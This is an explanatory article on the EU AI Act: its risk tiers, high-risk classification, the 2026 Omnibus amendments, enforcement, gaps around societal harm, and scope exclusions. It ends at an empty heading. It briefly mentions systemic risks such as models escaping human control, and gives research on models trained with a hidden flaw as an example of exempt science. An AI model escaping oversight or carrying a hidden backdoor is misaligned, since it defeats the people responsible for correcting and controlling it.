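# What the EU AI Act covers and leaves out: health, safety and fundamental rights, economic disruption, concentration of power and existential risk

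## How does the EU AI Act sort AI by risk?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI, sets conditions for a longer list of others, and leaves most AI alone. A product's treatment depends mainly on the harm it could do to people's health, safety or fundamental rights (the rights in the EU's Charter, such as privacy and non-discrimination). Other worries, such as mass unemployment, the concentration of power in a few firms or states, and human extinction, fit this scheme less easily, and people disagree about how far the Act covers them. Much of that disagreement depends on the details of how the law sorts AI.

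The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds people and companies in every member state as soon as it applies, whereas a directive sets a goal and leaves each state to write its own law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021. According to European Sources Online, the European Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024, and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, followed on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply on different dates. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, moved several of those dates. It is the Act's first amendment and has been in force since 27 July 2026.

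### Providers, deployers, systems and models

Most duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system professionally. When a bank buys software to screen job applicants, the developer is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Someone who uses a chatbot for personal reasons is neither. The law applies to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to providers and deployers abroad if the system's output is used in the EU (Article 2, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law firm Osborne Clarke's 2026 marked-up copy of the Act).

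Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Inference separates it from ordinary software that only carries out rules its programmers wrote. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, is a component that can do a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many systems. For example, a chatbot is an AI system with a language model inside it. The Act has separate rules for systems and models, and the risk levels below apply to systems.

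The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Nobody has to calculate this to classify a product. The legislators judged the risks in advance and wrote the results into lists, so a provider mostly looks up its product there.

### The levels

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview shows four levels of risk as a pyramid. The top level covers the practices that Article 5 bans, such as social scoring. The Commission counts nine of these practices. Article 5 now has ten lettered points, but the Commission counts the two added by the AI Omnibus as one. Those two cover non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

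High-risk systems are the next class, and the Act allows them only if they meet its mandatory requirements. The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists two ways a system can enter this class.

One route to high-risk status runs through product safety law. The AI must be a product, or a safety component of one, covered by an EU law listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices. That law must also require an outside body to check the product before sale. AI that helps to steer a surgical robot is a typical case. The AI Omnibus narrowed this route. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Act also mostly no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching AI requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

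An AI system can also be classed as high-risk without any link to a regulated product, if its intended use is listed in Annex III. The annex lists particular uses in eight areas, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) go through them one by one.

| Area in Annex III | Examples of listed uses |
| --- | --- |
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; recognising emotions |
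| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic or in water, gas and electricity supply |
| Education and vocational training | Deciding admissions; evaluating learning outcomes; detecting cheating in tests |
| Employment | Sorting job applications; managing workers |
| Essential services and benefits | Deciding on public benefits; scoring credit; pricing life and health insurance |
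| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence; assessing the risk that someone will offend |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Examining asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Assisting judges; influencing the outcome of elections |

This list is exhaustive, so an unlisted use inside one of the eight areas is not high-risk under Annex III unless the Commission adds it through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. Whether a system falls under a listed use depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Putting a human in charge of the final decision does not by itself take a system off the list. The European Commission points out that human oversight is one of the law's requirements for high-risk systems.

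There is an exit, which lawyers call the filter. A system on the Annex III list escapes the class if it poses no significant risk of harm and its job is minor in one of four ways:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a human has already finished;
- it looks for patterns or deviations in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
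- it prepares the ground for an assessment.

The exemption does not cover any system that profiles people, which roughly means using personal data to evaluate them automatically. The provider makes the first decision on whether a system is exempt, even though it would have to meet the Act's heaviest duties if the system were not. It must keep a written record of its assessment, which authorities can request later, and enter the system in an EU database.

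The transparency duties of Article 50 come below the high-risk class. Providers must ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition. The European Commission notes that each of these duties has exceptions.

The levels can overlap, and emotion recognition falls under three of them. The Act bans it in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons, treats it as high-risk elsewhere, and requires deployers to tell people when it is being used on them.

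Everything else carries no mandatory requirements of this kind. The European Commission (2025) estimated that 85% of AI systems fall into this group. The estimate dates from when the Commission was preparing the proposal, before ChatGPT, and it counts systems rather than users or effects, so it is at best a rough guide to how much of today's AI falls outside these requirements. Other law, such as data protection and consumer law, still applies to these systems. The Act also requires providers and deployers of any AI system to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Before the AI Omnibus softened this duty, they had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

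### The separate track for general-purpose models

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from its risk tiers, because their providers have duties however the model is used. They must document the model, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or escape from human control. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs to this group. The European Commission and the member states' representatives on the AI Board have accepted a voluntary Code of Practice as an adequate way to show compliance. If a company builds a language model into a high-risk system, the model's provider is responsible for the model and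 the system's provider is responsible for the system.

### An exam-marking tool, step by step

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* has a six-question checklist for cases such as a company selling schools a tool that reads pupils' essays and proposes marks.

The first question is whether the tool is an AI system. A tool that learned to mark from thousands of graded essays is one because it infers its marks, whereas a program that compares ticked boxes with an answer key probably is not. The second question is the tool's intended purpose, which is to mark work that counts towards a final grade. The product route does not apply, since no law in Annex I covers essay marking. Annex III does apply, because it lists the evaluation of learning outcomes, and the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page gives automated grading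 of tests and exams as an example.

The company might argue that the filter exempts the tool because a teacher confirms every mark, but a proposed mark still influences the result, so the tool stays high-risk. Under the transitional rules, if the company first sells the tool before the high-risk rules start to apply, it can keep selling the same design without meeting them until it changes that design significantly. A tool meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

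Small changes in purpose would alter the outcome. The filter exempts a calculator that averages marks the teacher has already given, because the European Commission considers this a narrow procedural task. It also exempts an assistant that checks a teacher's exam questions for ambiguous wording, because the assistant improves work the teacher has already finished. A language-learning app that corrects a user's essays but leads to no certificate is not on the list, even if it runs on the same model as the marking tool. Conversely, under Article 25, a school that turns a general chatbot into an exam marker can itself become the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties.

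### What a high-risk provider must do

Before selling the marking tool, the company would have to:

- run a risk-management process that identifies and reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights;
- train and test the tool on data that meet quality criteria, including checks for bias;
- write technical documentation that lets authorities judge whether the tool complies;
- design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively;
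- reach appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure that demonstrates that the tool meets the requirements;
- register the tool in the EU database.

For the uses listed in Annex III, the Act currently provides for outside assessors only in biometrics, so the maker of an exam-marking tool carries out its own conformity assessment. After selling the tool, the maker must keep monitoring it, report serious incidents and correct faults.

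The school, as deployer, has fewer duties. It must follow the tool's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, and tell pupils that the tool helps decide their marks. A public school must also assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

### The timetable after the Omnibus

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but the AI Omnibus delayed both dates. The legislators gave two reasons for the delay. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline for the technical standards that are supposed to set out how companies can comply in practice, and many member states were late in setting up authorities. The new dates are as follows.

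| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; the AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The new bans on intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material; marking of output from generative systems already on the market |
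| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The December 2026 changes described in William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) took effect on schedule. The Act's bans, transparency duties and rules for models now apply, but its rules for high-risk systems, which take up most of the text, do not apply for another year.

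### Who enforces it, and the fines

National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that polices unsafe products, supervise most AI systems. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The AI Omnibus also gave it exclusive supervision of two categories of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider or a company in the same corporate group, and the second is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first category has exceptions, including critical infrastructure and the courts. For example, the AI Office would supervise an exam marker that OpenAI built on its own model and sold, while a national authority would supervise the same product if a start-up sold it using a licensed model. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to the systems it supervises,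 and impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate.

Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed regulators more than a year after the deadline, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments, according to a Politico report cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*.

The maximum fine depends on the breach. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists the limits from the consolidated text: €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. Providers of general-purpose models face fines of up to €15 million or 3%. The higher of the two amounts applies to large companies, and the lower applies to small and medium-sized providers of AI systems.

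## Why do the Act's duties turn on health, safety and fundamental rights?

Article 1(1) of the AI Act sets the broad aim of a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". The articles that create duties are narrower. When a provider or authority must decide whether an AI system is dangerous enough to need action, the test is nearly always whether it could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

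*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) lists where the Act names each of these interests. Health, safety and fundamental rights appear together in the rules on risk management, instructions for use, human oversight and market surveillance, among others. The rule of law appears in only one article, Article 1(1). Democracy appears there, in the area of Annex III that covers courts and elections, and in a provision on which authorities supervise certain sensitive systems.

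| Provision | What it settles | Harms or interests it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 1(1) | The purpose of the Act | Health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment |
| Article 6(3) | Whether a system on the Annex III list escapes the high-risk class | Health, safety, fundamental rights |
| Article 9(2)(a) | Which risks the provider of a high-risk system must look for | Health, safety, fundamental rights |
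| Article 79(1) | When an authority may treat a system as presenting a risk | Health, safety, fundamental rights |
| Article 82(1) | When an authority may act against a high-risk system that follows all the rules | The same, plus "other aspects of public interest protection" |
| Article 3(49) | Which serious incidents a provider must report | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment |

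The filter in Article 6(3) depends on harm to natural persons (individual human beings). A provider who relies on it does not have to assess separately how the system might affect the courts or an election.

Article 79(1) applies to any AI system, high-risk or not, and can lead to a recall. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* shows, the legislators took the definition of a risky product from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance and narrowed it. The 2019 definition covers products that could harm consumers, the environment, public security or other public interests, but the AI Act adopts it only "in so far as" a system presents risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

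### The exceptions

*Article 82* (European Commission) covers high-risk systems that meet every requirement but still pose a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. A national authority can order the company to remove the risk. It must inform the Commission and the other member states, and the Commission then decides whether the order was justified.

This exception covers only high-risk systems, and an authority can use it only after an evaluation under Article 79, which starts from the narrower test. The Act also does not define "public interest". Gasiola and colleagues note that recital 7 refers to public interests "as regards health, safety, and fundamental rights", and a company could use that wording to argue that the extra phrase in Article 82 adds very little.

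The Act's definition of a serious incident includes environmental damage, but this only requires the provider of a high-risk system to report the damage after it has happened. Environmental damage is not a ground for classifying a system as high-risk.

"Fundamental rights" may already include democracy, the rule of law and the environment wherever the phrase appears, because Article 1(1) lists them after the word "including". Gasiola and colleagues lean towards this reading, which would mean there is no gap. But it would also make the exceptions redundant. If fundamental rights already covered the environment, the legislators had no reason to list environmental harm separately in Article 3(49). A court might still choose the broad reading, since EU judges give a lot of weight to a law's purpose, but a provider filling in a risk assessment will probably work from the words of Article 9.

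The legislators could have changed this in July 2026, but the AI Omnibus, in full the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left every provision in the table as it was. Its first recital describes the AI Act's purpose as protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and omits the other three interests. Its new rules also focus on health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a product that needs an outside check only because it might interfere with radio signals does not become high-risk.

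### A law about the internal market

Part of the reason is that the EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it, and no treaty article gives it a general power over AI. The AI Act's main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that the internal market works.

According to the recitals of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which explain the law without creating duties, some member states had already explored their own rules, and differences between them could have split the market and left companies unsure of their obligations. Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, on personal data, is the legal basis only for the Act's rules on police use of AI to identify people at a distance from biometric data, sort them into categories by such data, or assess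 the risk they pose. The AI Omnibus rests only on Article 114, on the internal market.

Because of this legal basis, the Act regulates AI mainly as a product that companies put on the market. A company that follows the rules can sell across the EU, and a member state cannot add its own restrictions on AI systems unless the Act permits them.

However, the legislators could have written a test for environmental harm into the AI Act on the same legal basis, so that basis does not explain why the tests stop at health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 114 requires the Commission to aim for a high level of environmental and consumer protection when it proposes internal-market laws. Smuha (2021) also points out in *Beyond the individual* that the EU based its first environmental laws on its internal-market power, because the treaties did not yet give it an environmental one.

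Narrow aims also leave more room for national law. Recital 9 preserves national laws that limit certain uses of AI in pursuit of legitimate public interests other than the Act's own, and gives labour law and the protection of children as examples. A government that wants stricter rules to protect democracy may struggle to argue that they pursue a different interest, because Article 1(1) makes democracy one of the Act's own aims, even though the Act's tests do little to protect it directly.

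### Fundamental rights in a product-safety law

The legislators modelled the Act on earlier European product laws, which helps explain their choice of tests. Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, traces that model to 1985. The European Community had been trying to harmonise national product rules in great detail, but that year the member states' governments agreed to put only "essential requirements" into law, mostly on health and safety, and to let European standards bodies work out the technical details.

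For example, the law requires that a toy not injure a child, and a standard specifies details such as how to test for sharp edges. If a manufacturer follows the standard, its toy is presumed legal. In 2008 the EU added stronger checks, before sale and by authorities afterwards, in a package called the New Legislative Framework. The AI Act copies this structure, including its conformity assessments, standards and market surveillance authorities.

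Ho-Dac, writing about the draft Act, calls the addition of fundamental rights unprecedented in laws of this type. Until then, the EU's Court of Justice had brought rights into internal-market law case by case. In *Omega*, for example, it accepted in 2004 that German authorities could ban a laser game in which players pretended to kill people, because the ban protected human dignity. The Commission justified the addition by pointing to features of AI, such as opacity and dependence on data, that can harm people's rights without injuring anyone, as when a hiring tool rejects women for being women.

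So the Act takes a method designed for physical injury and extends it to violations of rights. The method assumes an identifiable product with a maker, an intended purpose, and people it might hurt. It works well for the biased hiring tool, but less well for a harm that thousands of products cause together when none of them is faulty.

It also raises the question of who decides how much harm to a right is acceptable. Engineers writing a safety standard can draw on long records of accidents and tests, but no comparable records exist for human dignity. Ho-Dac reports open disagreement about whether standards should deal with rights at all. Some participants think rights should be left to political institutions, while others want developers to build rights into AI systems from the start. Ho-Dac argues that standards must take rights into account if they are to reflect what the law requires.

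### Harm to society

Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, thinks that the usual legal approach to AI misses societal harm. Smuha defines harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests, including a breach of their rights. Individual harm affects an identifiable person, and collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group. Societal harm goes beyond that sum and damages an interest held by society as a whole.

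If a facial recognition system often misidentifies people of colour, a man whom the police wrongly stop as a result suffers individual harm, and all the people whom the system misidentifies suffer collective harm. Everyone, including people the system never scans, also has an interest in living in a society that does not treat people differently because of their skin colour. Smuha counts damage to that interest as societal harm, along with damage to voters' trust in elections and to the integrity of the courts, which matters even to people who never appear before a judge.

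Societal harm of this kind tends to build up slowly, through many uses of AI by many organisations, so it is hard to trace to one cause. Laws that depend on individuals to enforce their own rights are poorly suited to it for other reasons too. People often do not know that an AI system has harmed them. If they do know, the harm may be too small to be worth a lawsuit, which Smuha calls the threshold problem. They may also have consented, for example by giving an app their data in return for a free service, even though the app then uses the data in ways that affect other people.

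Smuha published this argument in 2021, when the Act was only a proposal, and was thinking mostly of laws that individuals enforce in court. The final Act eases one part of the problem, which is who can start a case. Market surveillance authorities can act without waiting for a victim to sue. Under Article 85, anyone who has grounds to think a company has broken the Act can complain to an authority, without having to show that they were harmed themselves.

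Recital 5 recognises that AI can cause "societal or economic harm", but an authority that opens a case under Article 79 must still find a risk to somebody's health, safety or fundamental rights.

### Thirty million small harms

Suppose that 30 million voters in one EU country use an AI assistant to follow the news. Its maker has no interest in politics, but the assistant tends to leave out dull stories about candidates, which makes each user 0.2 percentage points less likely to vote.

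This gives each user a 1-in-500 chance of missing a vote they would otherwise have cast, and no user could prove that it happened to them. Across all users, it comes to 60,000 missed votes. If 45,000 of those would have gone to one party and 15,000 to its main rival, the first party loses 30,000 votes relative to the second, which is enough to change the result of a close election. In Smuha's terms, the individual harm is trivial, the collective harm is the 60,000 missed votes, and the societal harm is a government that the voters would not have chosen, which also affects people who have never used the assistant.

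The Act does little about this. Annex III lists AI systems that are intended to influence elections or voting behaviour, but this assistant is intended to deliver news. It is therefore not high-risk, and its maker has no duty under Article 9 to look for the problem. Article 79 still applies, but the authority would have to show a risk to fundamental rights, and the assistant has not stopped anyone from voting. If the company sold the same product to political campaigns as a way of reducing turnout, the product would be high-risk from December 2027, even though its effect on the election could be the same.

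Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, fills some of the gap. It requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess their effects on elections and public debate. The EU used the AI Omnibus to put AI systems inside these services under the Commission's supervision, citing the services' potential "to cause complex and large societal harms". The assistant in the example has 30 million users, who could decide a national election, but it falls below the 45 million threshold.

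### How far Charter rights reach

A defender of the Act can reply that fundamental rights are less individualistic than this suggests. The Charter protects the right to vote, the right to form and join trade unions, collective bargaining and the right to strike, equality between women and men, and access to a fair trial. Most of these rights make sense only in a society with working institutions. Collective bargaining, for example, requires workers to organize, and the right to a fair trial means little if the courts are corrupt.

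Smuha accepts much of this. Most human rights have a societal side, and people have used them to tackle problems that affect everyone. In the 2019 *Urgenda* ruling, for example, the Dutch Supreme Court relied on human rights to order the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions. But Smuha notes that claimants in such cases typically still have to show individual harm. This obstacle is lower under the AI Act, because an authority brings the case. Gasiola and colleagues add that courts can consider harm from the perspective of an individual, a group or society as a whole. An authority would therefore have some support for reading "fundamental rights" broadly.

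The reply works best where a societal interest matches a right that somebody holds. Discrimination is the clearest case, because a biased system harms equality in general by treating particular people unequally. Elections are a harder case, because the Charter's voting rights cover only European Parliament and local elections, not the national election in the example. The European Convention on Human Rights protects voting in national elections separately. A lawyer could rely on the Charter right to receive information instead, but would have to argue that a slightly boring selection of news interferes with it.

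The reply is weakest where no one's rights have clearly been infringed. Officials might gradually stop checking what their software recommends and lose the ability to explain or defend their own decisions, even while every decision is correct and gives citizens what the law entitles them to. Smuha regards this loss of accountability as damage to the rule of law. It may eventually lead to an unfair decision against someone, but by then the damage will have begun long before and will have many causes.

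The Act does protect some societal interests through its lists. Annex III covers AI that helps judges and AI meant to influence elections, and the legislators almost certainly wanted to protect the courts and democracy as well as individual litigants and voters. But these entries protect them only against the listed uses.

### Can harm to a right be measured?

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. For physical injuries, this can often be calculated. Some legal scholars think that combining the two makes no sense for rights. They see a right as a limit on what companies and governments may do to a person, which a company cannot respect by keeping violations down to an acceptable number. The Commission concluded in its 2021 impact assessment that it could not quantify the impact on fundamental rights, at least in money. Gasiola and colleagues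 note that it has not published a method for calculating risk since.

Gasiola and colleagues think that measurement and rights are compatible, but that each part of the definition allows several readings, some of which protect rights much better than others.

The probability of harm depends on how the event is defined. Suppose each user of the news assistant opens it 100 times during the campaign. The chance that a given session causes the user to miss their vote is then 1 in 50,000, the chance that a given user misses their vote is 1 in 500, and the chance that at least one user does is practically 100%. The Act does not specify which of these probabilities counts. Gasiola and colleagues make the same point about social media, where each post might affect a user's mental health only slightly but the effects add up.

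The severity of a harm has no natural unit. Money works as a measure of property damage, and courts sometimes put a price on violations of other rights. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court awarded one person €400 because the Commission had unlawfully transferred their personal data to a country outside the EU. At that rate, the same breach against 30 million people would come to €12 billion. But that total only adds up individual harms and doesn't measure the value of a fair election. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms from less to more serious instead of pricing them. Courts already do this when they decide that one right outweighs another, and Annex III is a rough ranking of uses.

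The last step is to combine the two. The obvious method is to multiply the probability of each possible harm by its severity and add up the results, which gives the expected risk:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is a possible harm, P(E) its probability and s(E) its severity. A system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a harm of severity 1,000,000 has an expected risk of 1, and so does a system with a one-in-two chance of causing a harm of severity 2. Most people would want much stricter rules for the first system, but expected risk alone cannot justify the difference.

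Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act follows a "severity-first" approach, in which the regulator first identifies the harms that could be very serious and then asks how likely they are. The ban on police use of real-time facial recognition in public places fits this description because it applies, with exceptions, however rarely the technology makes a mistake. So does Annex III, which lists uses that could seriously affect people's lives and then lets providers argue through the filter that their own system poses little risk.

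On this account, the legislators also weighed the harm against the purpose of the system, which is why employers may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons but not to monitor their staff's mood. They then weighed the remaining risk against the cost of regulating it. This is a reasonable explanation of why most AI systems have no mandatory requirements.

A severity-first approach is good at catching rare disasters, but it makes Smuha's threshold problem worse if the regulator measures severity one person at a time. The regulator would then screen out the news assistant at the first step, because a 1-in-500 chance of not voting is a trivial harm to any individual, and nobody would multiply it by 30 million. If the regulator asks how bad it would be for an election to produce the wrong winner, the severity is high and the assistant deserves a closer look. The Act doesn't specify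 which of these questions to ask, although the choice matters far more than any later calculation.

### Risk hacking

Companies will do much of this interpretation, and they have a stake in the outcome. A provider decides whether the filter exempts its system, and under Article 9 it assesses whether the remaining risks are acceptable. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose whichever reading of probability or severity makes their product look safest.

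Suppose the company with the exam-marking tool tests it on 1,000 essays and finds no case of discrimination. If it estimates the probability of harm from observed cases alone, it will put the risk at zero, however severe the harm would be. A more cautious statistician would say the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, the usual 95% upper limit after 1,000 trials without a failure. If the tool marks a million essays a year, that allows for up to 3,000 discriminatory marks. If the company tests only 100 essays and again finds nothing, the cautious limit rises to about 3%, or 30,000 marks, but the company's own estimate is still zero, which gives it an incentive to test less.

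Gasiola and colleagues propose requiring providers to report estimates under several interpretations, so that an authority can see how much the result depends on the method. This would help with probability, although small companies might struggle with the cost. It would help less with severity, where the main disagreement is over whose interests to count.

It is hard to predict how common risk hacking will be, because the duties that give providers a reason to do it do not apply until December 2027. The filter may leave less room for it than Gasiola and colleagues suggest, because a provider has to show that its system does one of four kinds of minor task. A tool that proposes marks does more than check a teacher's spelling, however low the provider estimates the probability of harm to be. Article 9 looks more vulnerable, since it requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" without saying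 how much risk that is.

The AI Omnibus has reduced public scrutiny, which could have provided a check. Providers that use the filter must still indicate in the EU database which of the four conditions they rely on, but they no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons, so journalists, researchers and competitors will see only the conclusion.

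## Which uses and stages of AI are exempt whatever their risk?

These tests matter only if a product falls within the Act's scope, and *Article 2* excludes several kinds of AI. Most of the exclusions depend on what the AI is for, who uses it or how far its development has gone. They apply however dangerous the AI is, so an army's targeting software is exempt even if it could kill many people.

### Military, defence and national security

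Under Article 2(3), the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. It also does not apply to AI systems to the extent that they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion covers foreign systems that are not on the EU market if people in the EU use their output only for those purposes, as when a European army buys satellite analysis from an American firm. It applies to any type of organisation, including a private contractor working for an intelligence service. But an army that uses AI to sort applications for civilian cleaning jobs would struggle to claim it.

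The Act excludes national security because it "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State" under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. Recital 24 relies on this rule and adds, for military AI, that public international law is a more suitable framework for regulating lethal force. The Treaty rule explains the military exclusion less well, because the EU has used its internal-market power for defence before, for example in a 2009 directive on how governments buy defence equipment. The legislators could probably have set some product rules for military AI, but they left it to the member states and international law.

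Digital-rights groups opposed the exclusion during the negotiations because they feared that governments would label the surveillance of protesters or migrants as national security to escape even the Act's bans. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about laws that made telecoms companies retain customer data, the EU's Court of Justice held that a state cannot avoid EU law merely by invoking national security. But that ruling concerned duties on private companies, and the AI Act's exclusion expressly covers private companies too, so the ruling may not help critics much.

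Defenders of the national security exemption can argue that an intelligence service cannot open its files to product inspectors, and that national constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still bind it. But the Act has no special procedure for checking whether a use serves national security, and a dispute would probably reach a court only if somebody found out about the use.

### One drone-vision system, two customers

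Suppose a company makes software that finds and follows people in drone footage, and sells it to an army and a police force. Police work is law enforcement, which the Act covers. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text, the definition of law enforcement includes preventing threats to "public security", so the case depends partly on the difference between public and national security. Recital 24 addresses products with more than one purpose.

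| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
| --- | --- |
| The company sells the software only to the army, for military use | No |
| The company sells the same software to the army and the police | Yes, and the company must make the product comply; the army's military use stays exempt |
| The army lends its drones to the police to watch a demonstration | Yes, and the police must make sure the system complies |
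| Police officers run the software purely for a national security operation | No, because the purpose decides |
| A rescue service uses the army's software to look for flood victims | Yes |

Even when the Act applies, the company may have few duties. If its software only tracks people without identifying them, it may not be on the Annex III list of high-risk uses. If the software recognises faces, it falls under the biometrics area of that list, and Article 5 may ban police from using it live in public places.

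It is less clear whether counter-terrorism is exempt. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice counted terrorism among the threats to national security. But the Act's ban on live facial recognition by police has an exception for preventing terrorist attacks, which would be unnecessary if all counter-terrorism were exempt. The Act therefore probably covers ordinary police investigations of terrorist offences.

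### Foreign police, cars and aircraft

Article 2(4) exempts foreign public authorities and international organisations that use AI under agreements on police or judicial cooperation with the EU or its member states, as long as they provide adequate safeguards for people's rights.

Most of the Act also does not apply directly to high-risk AI in cars, aircraft, trains and ships. These products have their own approval laws, and the EU plans to add AI requirements to those laws instead. For other products, such as medical devices and toys, the AI Omnibus allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's duties where product law already provides equivalent protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027, and the overall level of protection must not fall.

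### Personal use and open source

Article 2(10) exempts people from a deployer's duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. EU data protection law has a similar exemption for households, and authorities could hardly inspect private use at home. The exemption does not cover the software's maker. If a woman makes a deepfake of her brother for a family party, she does not have to label it, but the company behind the tool must still put a machine-readable mark on the output. If she starts selling deepfakes as a freelancer, she becomes a deployer and the exemption no longer applies.

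The open-source exclusion in Article 2(12) does take account of risk. It covers AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, banned by Article 5 or subject to the transparency duties in Article 50. Most of the systems it covers would face no mandatory requirements anyway, so the exclusion saves developers little work. It could matter more for enforcement, because Article 79 otherwise lets authorities act against any AI system that presents a risk. On a literal reading, they could not use it against an open-source program that ranks news stories without chatting to users or generating text.

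A separate exemption covers general-purpose models that are released openly. Their providers do not have to write technical documentation for authorities, supply information to companies that build on the models or, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, because open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Models with systemic risk do not qualify.

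The Commission interprets "open source" strictly. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires companies with many users to obtain separate permission. A model does not qualify if its provider charges for access or offers it only on the provider's own website alongside paid advertisements. But a developer may forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly target particular users.

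The Commission justifies the exemption with two arguments from the Act's recitals. Open models contribute to research and innovation, and publishing a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), architecture and instructions already provides much of the transparency that the documentation duties aim for. That transparency is a good reason to reduce paperwork but a poor one to relax safety duties, since publishing a dangerous model's weights does not make it safer. The legislators kept the safety duties for open models with systemic risk.

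### Scientific research

Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models, including their output, specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of ...". Recital 25 gives respect for the freedom of science as one reason. The exclusion applies however high the risk. A model that a university trained only to design viruses for research would be outside the Act, although biosafety laws would still apply to the laboratory.

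The words "specifically" and "sole" keep the exclusion narrow. A commercial chatbot that a chemist uses to plan experiments stays under the Act because it was made for many purposes. "Scientific" is harder to interpret because the Act does not define it. Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) uses REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, to distinguish the two. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Its category of product research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant.

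Pistillo takes two tests from this comparison: the scale of the research and its purpose. Researchers who train a small model with a hidden flaw to see whether safety training removes it would pass both. Engineers who look for ways to use their company's chips more efficiently would fail the purpose test.

Pistillo admits that both tests have problems. CERN's particle collider is clearly scientific but enormous, and EU data protection law treats technological development and privately funded research as scientific. Purpose is also hard to determine, because a discovery about how models work may later help a company train its next product. According to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines implementing AI Act*, stakeholders have asked for more detail on the research exemptions, particularly for pre-clinical research and the development of medical products.

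### Development before release

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development, including commercial development, on an AI system or model before its maker places it on the market or puts it into service. The company with the exam-marking tool can therefore build and discard prototypes without telling anyone, but it must meet all the requirements by the time it sells the finished tool. Product laws usually work this way because products rarely hurt the public before they are released.

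Testing in real-world conditions is not part of the exclusion. If the company tries out a prototype on real pupils, the Act applies.

### A powerful model that stays in the laboratory

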